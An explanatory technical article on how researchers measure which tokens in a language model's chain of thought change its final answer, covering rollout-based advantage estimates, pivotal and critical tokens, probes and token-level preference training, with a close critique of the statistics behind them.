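# Which tokens in a chain of thought change the answer, and how to tell them from formatting and filler

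## What it means for a token to change the answer

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before it gives its final answer. Writing one improves answers to hard problems, especially in mathematics, and the trace for a single problem can run to thousands of tokens. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word, a digit, a comma or a line break.) Many of these tokens, such as those in "Okay, let me think" or a blank line, contain no mathematics and look like filler. Researchers want to know which tokens an answer depends on, because long traces cost money, because training can reward filler along with useful tokens, and because people read traces to find out how a model reached its answer. But an answer can "depend" on a token in several different senses.

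### How a model writes a trace

A model writes in a loop. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; a sampling rule draws one; the drawn token joins the end of the text; and the model runs again on a text that is now one token longer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the prompt with everything written after it, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Any such Sₖ is a prefix: the prompt plus the trace up to a chosen point. Apart from the random draw, nothing but the prefix determines what comes next.

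Levy and colleagues compare a model writing a chain of thought to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person may read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, would do several sums mentally before writing one of them down, and might use private abbreviations, so an observer could easily misread the board. Levy and colleagues therefore treat reasoning tokens as stored state that lets the next round of computation continue from the last, and they deny that the tokens are a faithful account of the computation.

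Their example is a program that produces the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on), each of which is computed from all the earlier ones. The program writes down each number and uses the whole list as input for the next. It needs the list, but hardly anyone would say the list explains how the program got the next number. A second program could compute two numbers per round and write down only the later one, leaving gaps in the record. A third could work just as well by adding 10 to every number it writes and subtracting 10 when it reads the list back, so its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24.

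The Catalan programs show only what is possible and don't establish what language models actually do. Levy and colleagues themselves raise the hypothesis that training on vast amounts of ordinary prose inclines models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. But the possibility is enough to make appearance an unreliable guide, since a token that looks meaningless may carry information and a tidy-looking derivation may leave out most of the computation.

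### What a position holds besides its word

The network first represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream. Attention, one component of each layer, takes information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. By the upper layers, the stream at a full stop can therefore hold a good deal of information about the sentence before it.

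A position draws on earlier positions but never on later ones, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the state at a position stays the same when further tokens arrive. Software can therefore save part of each position's state (the "keys" and "values" that attention uses) in a KV cache. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that attention at a given layer uses the saved keys and values of that same layer, so a result that layer 30 produces at one position reaches later positions only from layer 31 upwards. If the model instead writes the result out as a token, the result enters at the bottom layer, and every layer can work on it.

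(The cache may seem to contradict the claim by Levy and colleagues that tokens are the only thing to persist between rounds. It does not, because the model could recompute everything in the cache, exactly, from the tokens. The cache saves labour and adds no information.)

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested how much information a line break can hold. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and studied the newline before the second line. They first used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal state. In the largest models of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), a probe on the newline predicted the coming rhyme word, on average eight tokens away, much better than a probe on the first word of the new line did. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run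 into another to see what that state causes. When they copied in the newline state from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though with only five pairs of prompts the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched. These two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the newline state.

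So a formatting token can carry information that its symbol does not express, and that information can also have no effect. Rhyme is also a favourable case. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but that even large models seldom plan far ahead.

### Value, advantage and entropy

To say how much a token changed an answer, one needs a measure of where the answer stood before. A rollout is one fresh continuation that the model samples from a prefix and runs to a final answer. The value of a prefix s, written V(s), is the probability that a rollout from s ends in a given answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, write Q(s, a) for the same probability once a particular step a has joined the prefix, and define the advantage of that step as the difference:

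A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They apply this definition to whole steps, but it also works unchanged for single tokens. The "given answer" can be either the correct answer or the model's original answer, and the choice matters when the original answer is wrong. An arithmetic error that leads to a wrong final answer has a negative advantage when measured against the correct answer and a positive advantage when measured against the model's original answer.

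Researchers estimate these probabilities by sampling rollouts and counting how often each answer appears. Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at each step. With 50 rollouts, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10, so small advantages can't be distinguished from noise unless the analysis pools evidence across steps. A decisive token is therefore one whose presence or choice changes the probability of the final answer by more than a stated amount, under a stated test. Du and colleagues set the amount at 0.1 for steps, and few steps reach it.

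Token entropy is a much cheaper quantity, since it needs no rollouts at all:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at that position, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and higher when the probability spreads over more. It measures uncertainty about the next token, not necessarily about the answer. Some training methods still use it to find the points where a trace could branch. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that weights each token's credit by its entropy, and argues that existing token-level methods of this kind don't show whether the token helped or hurt.

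The methods in question belong to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model is trained on whether its final answers check out. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of responses, scores each one, and computes, in the notation of *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026),

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. It then copies Âᵢ to every token of the response. Suppose that three responses out of four are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each token in the three right ones gets +0.58 and each token in the wrong one gets −1.73, whether the token is a product, a comma or "Okay". The literature calls this number an advantage as well, which is unfortunate, because it describes a whole response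 and says nothing about any particular token within it.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this a failure of credit assignment: the algorithm can tell good responses from bad ones but cannot tell which tokens made them so. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that uniform credit wastes part of each update on uninformative tokens and dilutes the signal at decisive ones. Both are right about a single response. Over many responses the picture is better, for a reason that *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) works out. A response's reward, less the value of the bare prompt, equals the sum of the advantages of all its tokens:

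R − V(s₀) = Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last value is simply the reward. Averaged over enough samples, the update therefore points in the same direction as it would if each token received its own advantage. If "Okay" opens right and wrong responses equally often, the pushes up and the pushes down cancel. With groups of four or eight responses they cancel only roughly, so the complaint about uniform credit is best understood as a complaint about noise and wasted samples.

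### Labels for wording

A natural way to sort the tokens of a trace is by appearance. Computed content consists of numbers, equations and intermediate results. Discourse markers, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Therefore", direct the reasoning. Formatting tokens, such as newlines, indents, heading marks and the box around an answer, lay out the text. Most of the remaining tokens are stock phrases such as "let me think". A filler token is any token whose wording contains no information about the problem, including those in stock phrases and in the rows of dots that some experimenters insert on purpose.

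Published schemes divide tokens into finer categories. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) used a language model to label the tokens of 1,000 traces on grade-school arithmetic with six categories: symbolic mathematics, arithmetic expressed in words, names of concrete things, pronouns and other references, narration of the reasoning, and grammatical filler. They also deleted tokens one by one, each time choosing the token whose removal least reduced the joint probability a model gave to the remaining trace and the answer.

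Symbols were kept longest, as one would guess, but narration and grammatical filler were removed at close to the rate of indiscriminate deletion, and arithmetic in words was removed faster than that. This may be partly because the score also rewarded keeping the remaining text probable, which would protect some small words regardless of their effect on the answer. Singh and Hakkani-Tür do not present their ranking as a causal account of the model's computation. Still, someone who cut the "filler" by category and kept the "mathematics" would have removed a noticeably different set of tokens. These categories describe wording, and determining what a token does to the answer requires an experiment.

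### Four questions about one small trace

An invented example helps here. A shop has 3 boxes of 14 pens, someone removes 5 pens, and the model must say how many remain. It writes:

`Okay, let me think. 3 × 14 = 42. 42 − 5 = 37. **Answer:** 37`

Every probability below is made up for illustration.

**Necessity** is how much worse the answer gets when a token or step is removed. "42" occurs twice, so deleting one copy tests very little. If we delete both and force an immediate answer, the model may still say 37, since a network can work out a sum this small within its layers. If we instead delete everything from the first "42" onwards and let the model continue writing, it will almost certainly write "42" again. Forcing an answer tests whether the model can do without the written number, while letting it continue tests whether it can restore the number. The derivation on the page is logically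 incomplete without 42, but whether this model needs the token to answer has to be tested.

**Would the token suffice?** Sufficiency is how much of the answer the model recovers when it gets the problem and only that token, step or subset of the trace. Given the problem and a bare "42", the model will probably subtract 5 and output 37. That means little if it also outputs 37 from the problem alone, so the test has to compare against the problem alone. The "37" after the second equals sign and the "37" at the end are both trivially sufficient, because the model can copy either one. It doesn't need either copy in particular, so a token can be sufficient without being necessary.

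Advantage measures how much choosing one token over another mattered. Suppose that after "3 × 14 =" the model writes "42" in 99 rollouts out of 100 and "52" in the other one, that "42" always leads to 37, and that the model never corrects the error after "52". The value is 0.99 before the choice and 1 after "42", so "42" has a negligible advantage of 0.01, whereas "52" would have had an advantage of −0.99.

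The pattern is general. Write p for the probability that the model chooses token a, and Q′ for the average value after the tokens that it might have written instead, weighted by their probabilities. Then

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q′)

Since values lie between 0 and 1, the size of the advantage cannot exceed 1 − p. A token that the model writes more than 90% of the time can therefore never pass a threshold of 0.1, even if the rest of the argument depends on it. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical formula that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in the trace. The step that works out a subexpression is logically required but has zero advantage. They argue that this is not a defect, because the step gives no new information about the model's final answer. That seems right, as long as zero advantage isn't taken to mean that the step is useless.

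A token's advantage therefore also depends on the model. If a weaker model working on the pens problem gets 3 × 14 wrong half the time and never recovers, the same "42" has an advantage of 0.5.

However, the advantage can be small even where entropy is high. If the model opens with "Okay", "So" or "First", each a third of the time, the entropy at that position is 1.58 bits, compared with 0.08 bits at "42". All three openings lead to 37 equally often, so each has zero advantage.

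**Did the position supply computation, whatever its wording?** Each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, and Levy and colleagues note that the resulting gain in capacity is small, fixed and independent of the token's content. This can be tested by replacing "Okay, let me think." with one dot per token and, separately, deleting it. If the model does as well with the dots but worse with the phrase deleted, the benefit came from the extra positions rather than the wording. The problem about three boxes of pens probably doesn't need the extra positions, but dots can support computation on some tasks.

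Deleting the phrase cannot show whether its words or its token positions affect the answer, because deletion removes both. Rollouts cannot separate them either. A rollout that does not open with "Okay" opens with "So" or "First", which also take up a position, so the phrase can have an advantage of exactly zero even when the positions it occupies contribute to the answer.

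## Rerunning the model from single tokens

The direct way to measure a token's advantage is to return to its position, force each alternative in turn, and count how often the rollouts reach each answer. Three groups published versions of this experiment in November and December 2024. Later researchers have mostly changed which positions they test and what they count as a difference.

### The procedure

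One test goes like this:

1. Take a finished trace, choose a position in it, and keep the prefix before that position fixed.
2. Read off the model's probabilities for the next token and list the plausible candidates, for example all those above 5%.
3. Append one candidate to the prefix and sample many rollouts.
4. Count how often each answer comes up.
5. Do the same for the other candidates and compare the counts.

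As an invented example, suppose a model gives "each" a probability of 0.7 and "all" a probability of 0.3, and that 60 of 100 rollouts are right after "each" and 10 of 100 are right after "all". The gap between the two candidates is 50 percentage points. The value before the choice is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so "each" has an advantage of +0.15 and "all" has one of −0.35. If the probability of "each" were 0.99 instead, the gap would still be 50 points, but the advantage of "each" would shrink to 0.005. Some researchers report gaps between candidates and others report changes along the trace, so their figures aren't interchangeable.

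A model forced to write "all" is in the same state as if it had sampled "all" itself, so any difference in the counts beyond sampling noise is an effect of the choice of token. That effect includes everything the model writes afterward because of the token, and the test cannot separate the token's own contribution from that of the sentence it opens.

### Forks along a trace

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, ran the test at every token of an answer. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. GPT-3.5 answered 30 questions from each of seven tasks, always writing its most probable token. At each position they forced each candidate token with a probability of at least 5% in turn, up to ten candidates, and sampled 30 rollouts from each. A second model extracted the final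 answers.

With only thirty rollouts, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 13. Bigelow and colleagues therefore averaged the answers over the candidates at each position, measured how far this average had moved from its starting point, and fitted a change-point model, which looks for sudden jumps in a series. A lasting jump affects every later position, so the change-point model can use many noisy estimates at once instead of comparing neighbouring tokens in pairs.

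In one trace, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972 to answer the question. For the first 33 tokens, the most common answer among the rollouts was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara" (who was born on that day in 1967), and from then on nearly every rollout ended in Mia Sara. In a physics question, the rollouts stayed split between answers until the model wrote the answer itself, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. We learn little about reasoning from the second kind of fork, because the first token of the answer decides the answer by definition.

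| Task | What it asks | Traces with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Yes-or-no symbolic puzzle | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many fields | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that chain several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
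| StoryCloze | A short story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The last column comes from a second analysis, which covers forks that the original trace passed without taking. At each position, Bigelow and colleagues added up the probabilities of all candidates whose outcomes differed strongly from those of the token actually written. Call this sum the hazard h(t). Survival to the end of the trace is then the chance of never sampling such a candidate:

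S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The printed formula subtracts the product of the hazards from 1, which would make survival rise with length, but the plotted curves correctly fall. A mean survival of 0.13 on MMLU would give a freshly sampled answer an 87% chance of leaving the original path for a substantially different outcome.

These survival figures are less reliable than the change points. With two possible answers, the threshold amounts to a shift of 42 points, which noise in 30 equally weighted rollouts would rarely produce. But Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each rollout by its probability. Rollouts are already sampled in proportion to their probability, so this weighting counts probability twice, and a few likely continuations can outweigh the rest of the thirty. Estimates that depend on only three or four rollouts would often differ by 42 points by chance. CoinFlip's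 mean survival of only 0.20 looks suspicious because none of its traces has a change point. The alternative tokens may really have led to different answers, or the hazards may be partly noise.

The analysis took about a million tokens per question, most of them spent on positions where nothing changed. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids most of this, called pivotal token search. It produced some of the training data for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The search estimates the chance of a right answer before and after a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, the search does not divide that stretch further. Otherwise it cuts the stretch in half and repeats the test on each half, until only single tokens with a large change remain.

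Abdin and colleagues illustrate such tokens with a competition mathematics problem that GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving at the start. They sampled 529 rollouts after every token of one solution, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, far smaller than the 20-point change they used as a threshold in this example. The token "negative" moved the solution from probable failure to probable success. The model gave it a probability of 31%, compared with 66% for "product". Later the token "(a)", with a probability of only 12%, put the solution at risk again. Other tokens with probabilities under 10% had little effect on the chance of success, so a low probability did not make a token pivotal.

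This solution also shows how halving can miss pivotal tokens. If one token in a stretch raises the success probability and another lowers it equally, the probability is the same at both ends and the search skips both tokens. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only when the success probability moves more or less steadily in one direction. They add that every token it finds is pivotal. That is true with exact probabilities but not always with sampled ones, because noise can push a token with little effect over the threshold.

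### Decisive tokens are often not mistakes

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the token that ruins a solution is the one human annotators mark as the error. They used 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, half to grade-school problems from GSM8K and half to competition problems from MATH. They sampled 64 rollouts after each token and defined the critical token as the first that met two conditions: no rollout from it was correct, and fewer than 5% were correct after every later token.

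The critical token and the marked error were in different places in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. On GSM8K the critical token came before the error 33 times and after it 32 times; on MATH it came before 56 times and after 31 times. It can come after the error because a model can write a wrong number and correct it later, so the error leads to a wrong answer only once the model stops recovering from it. It is more surprising that the critical token can come first, since the text up to that point contains no mistake that a reader would mark.

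*Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which replacing one word corrects the answer. In the problem, 7,000 of the 10,000 spectators at a match are men, the rest include five times as many children as women, and the model must find the number of children. The model begins by saying that it must first find the number of women. It then subtracts the men from the total, calls all 3,000 remaining spectators women, and gets 15,000 children. When Shi and colleagues replaced the word for women in the opening sentence with "remaining", the model found the 3,000 remaining spectators, wrote x + 5x = 3,000, and got the right answer, 2,500. The original word was correct, but it led the model to treat the result of the subtraction as the number of women.

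Abdin and colleagues found the same with pivotal tokens, which were often not mistakes. When solving one equation, phi-4 could multiply both sides by each denominator separately or cross-multiply at once. Both methods are valid, but phi-4 reached the right answer more reliably when it cross-multiplied.

Lin and colleagues found a critical token in 199 of the 200 solutions and took this as proof that such tokens exist, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A wrong solution ends in a wrong answer, so its value must reach zero by the last token of that answer. The rule would therefore find a token in nearly every wrong solution, even if the value had fallen gradually over a hundred tokens. It also selects the token where the value reaches zero, which may come well after the largest drop. If one token takes the value from 60% to 4% and a much later one takes it from 4% to zero, the rule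 selects the later one.

Their replacement test is better evidence that the choice mattered. They banned the critical token, let the model choose something else at the same position, and sampled again. About 30% of single rollouts were now right, compared with none before. (They also report that at least one of 64 rollouts was right in more than 90% of cases, but a 4% chance per rollout would be enough for that.) The 30% should be compared with the accuracy of starting the problem again. Shi and colleagues made that comparison on 100 wrong GSM8K solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a slightly looser rule for critical tokens (accuracy under 5% at the token and under 10% afterwards). Replacing the critical token corrected more answers than sampling whole new solutions did. However, they found these tokens by an exhaustive search that scored rollouts against the known answers, so the advantage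 isn't available to someone who doesn't know the answer.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied tokens where success becomes less likely, rather than those where it becomes impossible. They define a cliff token as one where the estimated probability of a right answer drops by more than a threshold that adapts to the case. This drop is much closer to advantage as the previous section defined it. Using seven models and three mathematics benchmarks, they compared rollouts from just before the first cliff with rollouts from just after it.

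Decisive tokens include formatting and grammar. Of the 100 critical tokens that Lin and colleagues found on GSM8K, 18 were function words (such as "of" or "the") and 15 were punctuation marks. On MATH the figures were 23 and 5. We can't tell whether these tokens are critical more or less often than others without knowing how common they are in the solutions. Bigelow and colleagues also found forks at punctuation. In a GSM8K problem whose answer was 21, two change points fell on opening parentheses. At the second, after "weekly consumption", the most common answer was $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

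Opening a parenthesis commits the model to an aside, and "by" commits it to a different clause, so the rest of the sentence may well be what changes the answer. We therefore can't conclude that the parenthesis itself holds anything about the answer. Rollouts locate the point where possible continuations diverge, which in ordinary prose is often a small word or a punctuation mark just before the content.

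### Training on single-token choices

Both Abdin and colleagues and Lin and colleagues wanted decisive tokens for training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. DPO is crude when applied to whole responses. The GPT-4o solution described above succeeded, so DPO would treat all of it as good. It would raise the probability of the token "(a)" especially strongly because that token was improbable, even though it had lowered the chance of success.

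Pivotal token search yields pairs of single tokens instead. The prefix is the prompt, a token that raises the chance of success is the preferred response, and one that lowers it is the rejected response. Abdin and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard questions. They trained the model with DPO on roughly 247,000 such pairs from mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, with a small amount of safety data. This raised the model's score from 47.3 to 53.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 77.1 to 80.5 on MATH. DPO on whole responses ranked by GPT-4o, without the pivotal-token pairs, reached 52.4 on GPQA and 77.6 on MATH.

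That result shows that single-token pairs can improve reasoning, but the gain may not have come from choosing pivotal tokens, because the two kinds of DPO also used different questions and different sources of judgement. A fairer comparison would use the same questions and pair up tokens at random positions.

Lin and colleagues could not afford rollouts for a whole training set, so they built a substitute called contrastive estimation. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on right solutions and another on wrong ones, then scored each token yₜ of a wrong solution by

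log sₜ = (1 + β) log P⁺(yₜ) − β log P⁻(yₜ) − log Z

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the two copies give to the token in its context, Z rescales the scores so that they sum to 1 over the vocabulary, and β is 1. A low score means that the copy trained on right solutions rarely writes the token there while the other copy writes it often. Their training method, cDPO, multiplies each token's share of the penalty on a rejected solution by 1 − sₜ, so the suspicious tokens bear most of it.

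The score does not cleanly separate harmful tokens from merely unpredictable ones. Suppose both copies open with "Okay", "So" or "First", each a third of the time. The formula gives each opening a score of 1/3 and so a weight of 2/3, though none of them affects the answer. A token that the first copy writes 10% of the time and the second 60% would get a weight close to 1. So cDPO concentrates on harmful tokens but also penalises a good deal of filler. Abdin and colleagues cite the use of learned substitutes like this as a reason to estimate success directly.

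cDPO still raised average scores across three models from 67.0 to 77.2 on GSM8K and from 30.1 to 33.4 on MATH500, a 500-problem test set. The best competing method, a variant of DPO with an extra term that keeps correct solutions probable, reached 75.4 and 32.3. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without token-level scores, which account for at most a point or two.

Ko and colleagues also trained on pairs of single tokens at the cliffs they had found. They classified cliffs as deterministic, uncertain or sampled-off, based on the token's entropy and whether it was the model's top choice. Training on uncertain and sampled-off cliffs improved accuracy more than training on deterministic ones. This would be expected if the model was nearly sure to write the tokens at deterministic cliffs, since such tokens can have only a small advantage and leave few plausible alternatives for training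 to promote.

### How large a gap would chance produce?

Yang, Wang and colleagues published a larger set of single-token comparisons, on models that write long reasoning traces, in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (October 2026). For the main set, they took 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts, and chose one position in one trace for each problem. Nearly all the positions were among the 5% with the highest token entropy. At each position, they forced every candidate token with a probability of at least 1% and sampled 128 rollouts from each, for a total of 2,715 candidates and 347,520 rollouts.

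At each position they subtracted the success rate of the worst candidate from that of the best. The mean gap was 7.3 percentage points, and at one position in ten it was 14.1 or more. At face value, a single word at an uncertain position typically changes the success rate by about 7 points.

But the best and worst of several noisy estimates will differ even if the candidates are identical. With 128 rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is

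√(0.5 × 0.5 / 128) = 0.044

or 4.4 points. The highest and lowest of five independent estimates lie 2.33 standard errors apart on average, which gives an expected gap of about 10 points from noise alone, with a 90th percentile of about 15. The mean number of candidates per position was 5.4, so five is if anything too few. The observed gaps are smaller than pure chance would produce near 50%.

The data may still contain real differences. Noise shrinks as the true rate approaches 0 or 100%. At 90%, the standard error is 2.7 points, and five equal candidates would show a gap of about 6 points. Many of these positions come thousands of tokens into a trace, where the outcome may already be nearly settled, and 40 of the 500 positions showed no difference at all between candidates. We would need to know the success rate at each position to tell how much noise to expect.

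Yang and colleagues did this calculation in an appendix. They gave all the candidates at a position the same success rate, pooled from the data, and simulated the whole experiment 5,000 times with the original numbers of candidates and rollouts. In every simulation, the average variance between candidates was smaller than in the real data. The chance of noise alone producing a variance as large as the real one is below 1 in 5,000, so some of the differences between candidates are real.

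They don't report how much larger the real variance was than the simulated variance, and the p-value alone isn't enough to work it out. Because each simulated average covers 500 positions, these averages would scatter by only about 4%, by a rough calculation, so a real variance about 15% above the noise would have exceeded all 5,000 of them. The true excess may be far greater, but on the published figures the 7.3 points could be mostly noise, and it would be wrong to quote them as the effect of choosing one token over another.

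A further check in the same appendix adds less support than it appears to. For each pair of candidates at least 8 points apart, Yang and colleagues computed the probability that the one with more right answers is truly better, and all 729 pairs came out above 90%. But the calculation ignores the fact that the pairs were selected for their large gaps. With 128 rollouts, the smallest gap that qualifies is 11 right answers, or 8.6 points, and near 50% accuracy that gap is enough to give a probability of about 92%. Two identical candidates that landed this far apart by chance would therefore pass too.

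Splitting the rollouts fixes this without new data: 64 are used to pick the best and worst candidates, and the other 64 to measure the gap between them. The luck that helped a pair get selected then doesn't inflate its measured gap, so the average gap over all positions is an unbiased estimate of how much those choices matter. Any study that searches a trace for its largest jumps has the same problem and can use the same fix.

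### Predicting the better candidate from inside the model

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model's internal state at a candidate token already indicates how likely the model is to succeed from there. They trained linear probes on that state to predict each candidate's success rate relative to the others at the same position. For pairs whose success rates differed by at least 8 points, they measured roughly how often the probe ranked the better candidate higher, where guessing gives 50%. The best probe on Qwen3-1.7B scored 58.7% using only four numbers from the output of layer 9's multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The best probes on two 8-billion-parameter models scored about 62%. Ranking the candidates by the model's own next-token probability gave 48% to 51%.

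The signal is weak, and selection makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. Yang and colleagues chose the best of 672 combinations of layer, type of state and number of dimensions by the same score they report, 58.7%. When they shuffled the success rates, the score fell to 50%, but they shuffled only for combinations they had already selected, so this control doesn't measure how much choosing the best combination raised the score.

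They also tried the selected dimensions at new positions of somewhat lower entropy in the same 500 traces, which is a better test. The four from layer 9 fell to between 48% and 52%, depending on how the probe combined them. Two dimensions from layer 17 still scored 57% to 61%, though next-token probability alone reached 55% there. Something in layer 17 seems to carry information about the outcome. Noise in the success rates also limits how well any probe can score, so these percentages may understate the underlying signal.

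The final experiment used a layer-17 probe to steer the model. On 100 problems not used to train the probe, Qwen3-1.7B generated its first 4,000 tokens as usual. Over the next 4,000 tokens, the probe chose the candidate at up to 64 high-entropy positions, and 128 rollouts then measured the success rate. It rose from 50.2% without intervention to 54.5%, a gain of 4.3 points (95% interval 0.6 to 8.3). Choosing at random among the same candidates gave a gain of 1.6 points. The difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 6.2, so the experiment does not establish that the probe's choices beat random ones. The gain is small either because the probe is a poor guide or because most of these choices matter very little, and the noise calculation above suggests that the second is at least part of the reason.

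### What it costs

Suppose that we want to tell a success rate of 50% from one of 60%, with the usual 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of rollouts needed from each prefix is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

A trace of 2,000 tokens has about 2,000 prefixes, and a rollout from a prefix generates about 1,000 tokens on average. At 385 rollouts per prefix, testing every token in a single trace requires generating about 770 million tokens. Forcing alternatives at each position, as well as testing the tokens the model wrote, would multiply that total.

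This estimate is also too optimistic. With 2,000 comparisons at the 5% level, about 100 tokens that have no effect on the answer would test as significant by chance. Keeping the chance of any false positive in the whole trace at 5% requires about 1,250 rollouts per prefix, which raises the total to 2.5 billion tokens.

The number of generated tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has both more prefixes and longer rollouts. With 64 rollouts per token, Lin and colleagues needed about 580,000 extra tokens for an average GSM8K solution and 7.6 million for an average MATH solution. Those figures imply solutions of only about 135 and 490 tokens. For a 2,000-token solution, 64 rollouts per token would require 128 million extra tokens. Yang and colleagues used 2,755 GPU-hours on their main set, including selecting the problems, or about five and a half GPU-hours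 per position.

If a trace has a single pivotal token, repeatedly halving the trace finds it after testing about 13 prefixes instead of 2,000, using about 5 million tokens. Contrastive estimation needs no rollouts from individual tokens, and Lin and colleagues estimate that it takes 0.002% of the compute that rollouts do. Their estimate treats processing a whole training example as equal to generating one token, and it omits the 64 solutions they sampled per problem to train the two copies of the model. On GSM8K, generating those solutions alone takes about 1.5% of the compute that rollouts do, so the saving is still large. Other preference methods also need samples of this kind.

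Shi and colleagues replace most of the search with paraphrases. They put a reworded question before the original solution and look for positions where the model's top choice no longer matches the token it wrote, which takes one pass over the text per paraphrase. On 100 wrong GSM8K solutions, success rates were near zero after the flagged tokens more often than after random ones, and replacing the flagged tokens corrected more answers. Ko and colleagues have published their token-level rollouts so that others can analyse them without generating new ones. Treating each sentence or step as one unit takes even less compute, since a 2,000-token trace may contain only about a hundred of them.

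## Rerunning the model from each step

Most studies of long reasoning traces rerun the model from the start of each sentence or paragraph instead of each token, partly to save compute. In a blog post about their own experiments, Bogdan and Macar estimate that a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. Sentences are also easier to classify. A sentence usually makes a single claim, so researchers can label it as a plan, a calculation or a doubt and then compare the types, which they could hardly do with tokens like "by" or an opening parenthesis.

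Scoring larger units hides some effects, though. As in pivotal token search, if the chance of a right answer falls and rises by the same amount within a sentence, the changes cancel out. When a sentence has a large advantage, the rollouts don't show which of its words was responsible. A newline or a stock phrase gets the same score as the sentence around it, so the scores can't separate formatting from content within a sentence.

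Alternatives are also harder to test for a whole sentence than for a single token. A researcher can force each plausible token at one position in turn, but a sentence has too many alternatives to try them all, and many of them only reword the original.

### Replacing a sentence with a different one

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten competition problems from MATH that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For every sentence they sampled 100 rollouts from the prefix that stops just before it and 100 from the prefix that includes it, and compared the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

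D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

Here P(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a without the sentence, Q(a) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more. Bogdan and colleagues call this the resampling importance of the sentence.

A rollout from just before a sentence often begins by writing nearly the same sentence again, which can hide how much the sentence matters. Suppose a plan leads to a right answer 80% of the time, other openings lead to one 30% of the time, and 60% of rollouts restate the plan. Rollouts from just before the plan are then right 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, or 60%, of the time, so the plan seems to add only 20 percentage points, although it does 50 points better than the other openings.

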